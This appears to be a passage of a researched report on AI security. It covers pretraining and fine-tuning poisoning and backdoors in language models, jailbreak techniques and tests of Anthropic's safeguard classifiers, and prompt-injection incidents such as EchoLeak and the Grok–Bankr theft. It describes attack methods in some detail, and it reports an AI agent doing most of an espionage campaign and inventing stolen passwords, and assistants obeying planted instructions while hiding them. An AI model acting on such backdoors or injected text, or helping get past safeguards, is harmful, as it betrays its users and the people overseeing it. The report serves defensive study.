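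The backdoor in this experiment makes a model produce gibberish on command, which is only a nuisance and may be unusually easy to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce bad code or get around safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the experiment makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

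The models were also small, with at most 13 billion weights. A model with 520 billion would be 40 times as large. The amount of training matters too, because many developers now use far more than 20 tokens per weight. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, while Souly and colleagues used at most 40. Nobody has published a test of whether 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model trained on that much clean text.

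The researchers also tested a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API.

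The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into a product. When they continued pre-training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In 2026, other researchers studied whether backdoors survive the later training.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

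Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then trained each on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

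One of the triggers was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at a particular company might type without any help from the attacker. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. (If every prompt were equally vulnerable, the largest agent's rate would mean that about 8% of single attempts succeeded. If some prompts were more vulnerable than others, the average would have to be higher.) The backdoor rarely showed right after pre-training, when the models hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. It emerged in the first stage of clean training, which taught them that format, and the two later stages barely changed the largest model's rate (92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three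 stages, respectively). The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an agent responded to the trigger. Others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair. The factual documents produced the 92.7% result, while the imitated conversations reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habitual response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

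But 0.1% of their dataset was about 500,000 documents. They also tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. In a single training run, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough to produce gibberish at every model size. This is the best evidence so far that a complex backdoor takes much more poisoned data than the 250-document figure suggests, at least if the backdoor has to survive later training.

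Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that model size had the opposite effect. Clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison from their largest model than from their smallest. They tried to make models prefer one brand over another, such as Citroen over Renault, without any trigger. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference by 19 percentage points, and 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

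A third result suggests a possible explanation. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests containing a certain phrase. Poisoning about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to make it work on more than 90% of such requests. Clean preference training then disabled the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used the same collection of safety preferences in one of their clean stages, but their backdoor survived. That collection teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests, which is the behaviour the first backdoor changed, but it has little to do with typing commands. Clean training may mostly repair the behaviour it covers. If so, developers can't assume that safety training has removed a backdoor that affects unrelated behaviour.

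### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned copy replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

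A simplified version of their explanation fits in two equations. Let $a$ be how strongly the model associates German with the number task, and $b$ how strongly it associates German with the name. The poisoned examples always combine the two, so they only establish that

$$a + b = 1$$

Training tends to satisfy this with a large $a$ and a small $b$. If Michael then asks for a short story, only $b$ applies, and the model answers in English. The clean examples have the same task without the name or the German influence, so they add

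$$a = 0$$

which leaves $b = 1$.

The poison doesn't have to come from a copy of the target model. In another test, Clarke and colleagues used obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. Adding clean examples with current bird names raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9% when the user was called Michael.

These results are consistent with the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, in which more clean data made little difference. Those datasets always contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful questions without the trigger that were answered with refusals, so the model was trained on the contrast between the two from the start.

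Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, which had 4 and 8 billion weights in the language tests. Unrelated clean data also didn't produce the effect on its own. Still, a company that tests a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing in its own clean examples.

### Getting documents into a training set

To use this attack, an attacker must be able to get documents into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions, and calculated the cost of buying the expired domains among them and changing the pictures. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, and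 the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Obtaining entries with suitable captions for this test would have cost up to $1,000.

They also studied Wikipedia, where volunteers usually revert malicious edits within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve any edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the page. The researchers estimated that an attacker who timed edits to the predictable snapshot schedule could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They didn't test this estimate with real edits, and they didn't account for the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on an attacker.

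Most text for language models comes from general web crawls, where an attacker can't know which pages a developer will use. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those got through a published set of filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

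At a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the dataset, or around 6,300 if every page accepted comments. A bot could try that many. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain far less poisoned text. The estimate also comes from a simulation, and real websites may block the bot.

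### Poisoning outside the laboratory

An early case was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users. Microsoft withdrew it from Twitter within a day of its launch in March 2016, after users got it to post racist messages, partly by exploiting this learning.

There is much less evidence of attacks on large training sets. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on two image datasets. They found one suspicious domain, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

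Some groups want to influence what models learn. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. It describes the network as a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. These citations don't prove that the sites changed any model's weights, because a chatbot with web search can cite a page it never trained on.

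TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes how activists and artists have also tried to spoil training data. Nightshade, for example, alters pictures so that an image model trained on them learns the wrong associations. Nobody appears to have confirmed an effect on a commercial model, but that is only weak reassurance about backdoors, because a successful one would have no visible effect until somebody used the trigger.

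### What each defence needs to know

Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This advantage helps only a defender who has some idea of what to look for.

A hash check rejects harmless changes to a file, such as resizing a picture, as well as malicious ones. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million images from one old dataset were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a developer who enforced the hashes would lose the other 1.8 million. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply its editors' corrections before releasing it, but this works only if the editors recognise the malicious edits. Provenance records require a trustworthy starting point, and a general web crawl has no trusted original. Graf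 and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or giving less weight to pages where strangers can post. Both measures require knowing only who could have written the text.

Filters need to know what poison looks like. Random gibberish is easy to detect, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that quality filters can remove most of the poison from fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly everything, because so little poison is enough. But an imperfect filter still makes the attack more expensive. If it removes a share $r$ of the poisoned documents, an attacker who wants 250 to survive has to get

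$$N = \frac{250}{1-r}$$

documents as far as the filter. That is 2,500 if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. False positives are also cheaper here than in a chatbot, since a developer can throw away 0.1% of a web crawl without harming any customer. The harder problem is poison that reads like ordinary technical writing, or a list of numbers that is harmless on its own.

To find a backdoor in a finished model, a defender needs a clue about either the trigger or the planted behaviour, and ordinary capability tests don't provide one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible three-token triggers, so trying them all is impractical. A defender who suspects a particular behaviour, such as downloading and running a program, can search for inputs that make it more likely.

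A developer can train the model further on clean data without finding the trigger, but evidence from 2026 suggests that this training may need to cover the behaviour the attacker changed. Retraining from scratch is more thorough but costs as much as the original pre-training. The developer must also know which documents to leave out, or the new model will learn the same backdoor.

Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do. A company can run the agent on an isolated machine, limit the commands available to it, and require a person to approve the risky ones. The company has to know in advance which actions are dangerous, but it doesn't need to know the trigger or how the backdoor got there. These checks work well against a command that downloads an unknown program. They would work less well against a backdoor that makes a coding agent add a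 subtle security flaw to the software it writes, because writing software is what the agent is supposed to do.

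## Bypassing safety features: the tests of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers

A jailbreak works on a finished model and needs only an ordinary account, whereas an attacker has to plant a backdoor during training. Safety training usually doesn't remove the ability that the attacker wants. Anthropic has tried to compensate for this weakness with safeguard classifiers and has published unusually detailed tests of them.

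### Why safety training can be bypassed

Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work in *Jailbroken* (2023), one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and they penalise it for refusing harmless instructions. An attacker can therefore surround a harmful request with innocent-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing it.

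Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers an enormous range of languages, formats and styles, whereas safety training uses far fewer examples. A model may therefore interpret a harmful request correctly but fail to refuse it, because none of its refusal examples resembled the form of the request.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, and reports that the combinations can succeed. That makes sense if refusal works best on prompts similar to the training examples, because a combined attack resembles them less than either technique alone. Neither explanation is settled, though. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for specific failures as "insufficiently understood".

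The main families of attack are these:

- Role-play attacks present the request as part of a story or a professional scenario.
- Obfuscation attacks disguise the wording of the request, the answer or both.
- Decomposition attacks split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless separately.
- Multi-turn attacks approach the forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation.
- Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with examples of a model complying.
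- Automated attacks use a program, often another language model, to write and test variations.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each of $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

In an automated test in 2025, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts got past Anthropic's classifiers. At that rate, an attacker making 16 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of getting past them at least once, and 67 attempts would raise that chance to 95%.

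Real attempts aren't independent. The 4.4% is an average over many requests and methods, and some of them may never work. If half of the requests have an 8.8% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance, the average is still 4.4%, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has answers to only about 50% of them, compared with the 98.9% the formula gives. Such variation always lowers the result, because $(1-p)^N$ is a convex function of $p$, so its average is never less than its value at the average $p$.

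The formula therefore overestimates the chance of success for an attacker who keeps repeating the same attempts, and it can underestimate the chance for a skilled attacker, who learns from each refusal and raises $p$. Once a method works, the attacker may also be able to reuse it on many other requests without searching again. The defender can learn too, since an account that sets off the classifier a hundred times is conspicuous, and banning it stops the attacker until they open another.

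### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks. The system starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should allow and block. A constitution for chemical weapons might allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are as important as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry might block all chemistry.

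The researchers then had a model without safety training write requests and answers in every category. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. They added harmless requests from contractors and fine-tuned two language models on the combined data, one to screen inputs and one to screen outputs.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful:

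$$s_t = \Pr(\text{complete answer is harmful} \mid y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

The system stops the answer at the first token for which $s_t$ exceeds a threshold, so a user may see the beginning of a harmful answer. In one test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, which briefly looked like a universal jailbreak.

### The bounty test and the automated test

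Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and gave them two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why published summaries give the figure as "over 3,000".

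None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when the researchers accepted answers with half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions by that standard. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report contained more than five, though the most successful participant got six by combining several methods. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest.

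The prototype classifier performed strongly against attackers, but it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. Refusing so many requests also made attacks much easier to block.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that got answers to only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs reliable answers at many steps. If the attacker needs a detailed answer at every step and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of completing ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%, and the chance of completing twenty is about 1 in 27,000. The researchers present a similar calculation only as an illustration, since it treats the steps as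 independent. An attacker could also retry the difficult steps or find the missing information elsewhere. Willison's objection is strongest for short tasks, where the attacker may need only one answer.

For an automated test, the researchers used a better list of permitted content to train classifiers that needed less computing. They generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, reports that 86% of the prompts worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

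The 86% figure is high partly because the researchers had removed prompts that failed even on an unrestricted model. On a sample of what the bounty participants typed, Claude gave a sufficiently harmful answer only about 14% of the time without classifiers and 0.5% of the time with both. Many participants had probably changed the meaning of their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unguarded model no longer gave the forbidden answer.

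### Attackers who adapt

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the new classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. In total, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours and holding more than 300,000 chats. No one succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic accepted one of their methods as a universal jailbreak and judged another borderline. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

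Anthropic pointed out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and trained the classifiers on the new attacks. These are fair points, but the participants had only one week and a modest prize to work for.

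The automated test used a fixed list of prompts, whereas human participants could study each refusal and change their approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues designed attacks that adapted to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A defence's success against old attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

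### The 2026 version

By January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had found two weaknesses in the original design, which they report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Some attacks scattered pieces of a request through harmless material, which kept the input classifier from recognizing the whole request. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it could be understood only alongside the question, which the output classifier didn't have. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the question and answer together.

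Disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive a wrong answer. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

The combined classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair, so the researchers developed the two-stage system mentioned earlier in connection with distillation. Its first stage is a linear probe, a logistic regression that takes the guarded model's internal activity at each token as its input. The probe needs little extra computation because the model already produces that activity. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while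 a small separate classifier needs 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe was harder than running it because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge unfinished ones. Two answers can start with the same harmless sentences before one becomes dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. The researchers gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens to stop one odd word from triggering a block.

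In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the exchange is blocked. Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, apparently because the probe's mistakes differed from the classifier's.

Anthropic ran a bounty test on each stage of the design. It counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

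| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

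Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no method got the system to answer all eight questions.

The final system clearly uses less computing than the old pair, but it is less certain that it is more secure. If it were as weak as the old pair, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. That figure assumes that attempts are independent, which favors the new system. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

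Most of the fall in refusals seems to have come before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, or 500 refusals per million requests instead of 3,800. But the old pair of classifiers, once retrained and recalibrated, refused only 0.073% of traffic.

### What independent testers found

The bounty results also depend on who takes part. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier version, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique's search sets off many blocks, so a company is more likely to notice it by looking at an account's whole history than by judging each request separately.

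The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to break a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The newer system required a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. By the time of the report, the institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

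The improvement was also uneven. Some recent systems could be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, and even the better ones were often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. More capable models weren't reliably more robust. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the smaller classifier guarding it doesn't. This is much like the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described within a single model.

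More recent tests had similar results. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies the model) says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, while the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

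The research group FAR.AI got a more encouraging result in July 2026, when it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attacks costing up to about $14,000 produced no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. The GPT-5.6 result doesn't necessarily contradict the UK institute's. OpenAI had fixed the attacks reported before launch, and a more skilled or better-funded team than FAR.AI's might still succeed.

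### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It gave selected organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

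Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a reported jailbreak in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

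Anthropic said the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. In its view, the Amazon method had reached only this safety margin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said that thousands of hours of testing by governments and private groups had found no universal jailbreak.

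The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Nearly all of these details come from Anthropic, which says the government's letter gave no specifics. It's therefore hard to judge whether officials overreacted or knew of something worse.

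The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. For example, a jailbreak that helped a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been rated serious in December 2021, when no tool could find the vulnerability, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

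### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Attackers have also used jailbreaks in real operations. In November 2025, Anthropic described one in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, and confidently attributed it to a Chinese state group it calls GTG-1002. According to the report, the group used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

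The attackers combined role-play with decomposition by telling Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company and splitting the operation into small tasks that looked routine. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were designed to target weapons of mass destruction, not hacking. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

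Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Anthropic published none of the usual technical evidence, such as server addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, so other companies couldn't check the attribution or look for the same attackers in their own networks. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group questioned why attackers should get so much more out of these models than everybody else does. Kevin Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and Anthropic itself reported that they relied mostly on standard tools. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second.

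The claim of 80 to 90% is the weakest part, because it depends on how Anthropic divided the work. A person who chooses the target and decides when to steal the data may perform few of the actions but supply most of the skill. The claim that the attackers got Claude to help is more credible, because splitting up tasks and inventing a respectable purpose are well-known ways around safety training, and admitting that they worked was embarrassing for Anthropic.

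### Whether jailbreaks matter when anyone can download a model

People often argue that this effort achieves little because an attacker can simply download an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that such models are very hard to protect. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifier, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer hosts. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it defended Fable 5 by pointing out that other models could find the same vulnerabilities.

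The institute replies that safeguards give defenders time to prepare. Citing outside estimates, it put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months in 2025. If a new capability appears first in a well-defended closed model, defenders have those months to repair software before everyone can use the capability. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Its value depends on whether defenders use the time, and distillation can shorten it by helping open models catch up.

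The argument from open models therefore holds for abilities that those models already have, but not for abilities that only the newest closed models have. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber work, they pass the request to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as that model on such work. The unrestricted Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests such as writing exploits. A jailbreak that closed this gap completely would give an attacker abilities that no downloadable model yet has.

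If Anthropic's account is right, GTG-1002 used Claude, a closed American model that isn't sold in China, even though open models were available. Presumably Claude was better at the work or easier to use. That choice exposed the operation to Anthropic, which could see the requests on its own servers, ban the accounts and warn the victims. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no AI company could have seen the requests.

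## Stealing data through an AI assistant: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

People who jailbreak a model attack it through their own accounts, whereas a prompt injection attacker often has no access to the assistant and only needs it to read something they wrote. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak, which allowed a single email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, send a company's private data to an outsider.

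### Telling an injection from a jailbreak

Jailbreaks and prompt injections usually differ in who the attacker is and whose rules they break. In a jailbreak, the user breaks the developer's rules, for example by getting help with a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider makes the assistant act against the wishes of its user or of the company that runs it. The requested action may be ordinary, such as forwarding a document, and wrong only because an outsider requested it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives little protection.

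The distinction is harder to draw when one AI system passes text to another. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, lets people trade by posting plain-language orders on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, including the account of xAI's chatbot Grok. In May 2026, an attacker got Grok to decode a Morse code message and post the result, an order to Bankr's bot. The bot carried out the order and transferred 3 billion tokens of the currency DRB, worth about $200,000, to the attacker.

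The attacker was a Grok user who disguised a request, a common jailbreak technique. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* says the Morse code got the order past filters that might have caught it in plain English. But decoding Morse code breaks no obvious rule, so this was at most a mild jailbreak. For Bankr's bot, the attack was a prompt injection, because an outsider's words arrived in a post from the account that controlled the wallet.

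The theft also depended on a membership token that gave Grok's wallet wider transfer rights. Attack of the Fanboy reports that the attacker sent Grok this token, while The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that the attacker found it already in the wallet. Bankr's developer said 80% of the money had been returned, which leaves about $40,000 missing. Confirmed losses from prompt injection seem to be rare, and this is one of the clearest cases.

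### Why a model can't tell instructions from data

The single run of text that a model receives might contain the operator's instructions $s$, the user's question $u$ and an email $d$. The model calculates the probability of each token of its answer from all three together:

$$q(y_t \mid s, u, d, y_{<t})$$

This calculation does not limit $d$ to supplying facts. Developers put markers around the parts of the input and train the model to give the operator's text priority. But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is only a learned tendency, so unusual wording can overcome it.

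An AI assistant often can't tell from a sentence's wording alone whether to treat it as an instruction. If an email says "Please send the contract to our accounts team," the assistant should report the request when the user asked for a summary, but carry it out when the user asked it to deal with the email. The assistant has to infer which the user wants, and an attacker can word the email to encourage the wrong inference.

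### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot answers questions by searching the emails and files that an employee can open and adding the relevant ones to its prompt. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Aim Security's attack used this search.

The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a business request to a human colleague, so it gets past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something related. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and treats the attacker's text as instructions. The instructions are to pick out the most sensitive information Copilot has, put it in the address of an image, include that image in the answer, and not mention the email.

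A web address can carry data because whoever runs the site sees the whole address that a visitor requests. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but it recognised only one of the usual ways of writing them. The employee didn't need to click anything, since the program loaded images automatically. It could load them only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and this service passed the data to the attacker. Microsoft had a defence at nearly every step, but each covered only the cases its engineers had expected.

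Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, which is accurate but slightly misleading, because the employee still had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. The attacker therefore couldn't choose when the theft would happen or be sure that it would.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the flaw's entry in an international catalogue, which includes two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker could use the flaw over the internet without much difficulty, without an account and without any action by the victim. Microsoft also judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some information as well as read it. Under the scoring formula, the wider reach alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the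 ability to alter information raises it to 9.3.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it publicly on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's word because Copilot runs on the company's servers.

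Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Here "real-world" means that it worked on a real product, not that it had victims. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the user to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

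### The three conditions for theft

Willison (2025) responded to EchoLeak by pointing out that he had seen similar attacks on a dozen other products. He calls the cause the "lethal trifecta": a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and has a way to send data out. Two other attacks that researchers reported to the companies have the same three parts:

| Attack | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
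|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Emails and files the employee could open | An outside email | The address of an image |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT's research agent) | A Gmail inbox | An email with hidden text | The address of a page the agent visited |
| Reprompt (consumer version of Copilot) | The user's personal information and recent files | A link that filled in the prompt, then replies from the attacker's server | Requests to that server |

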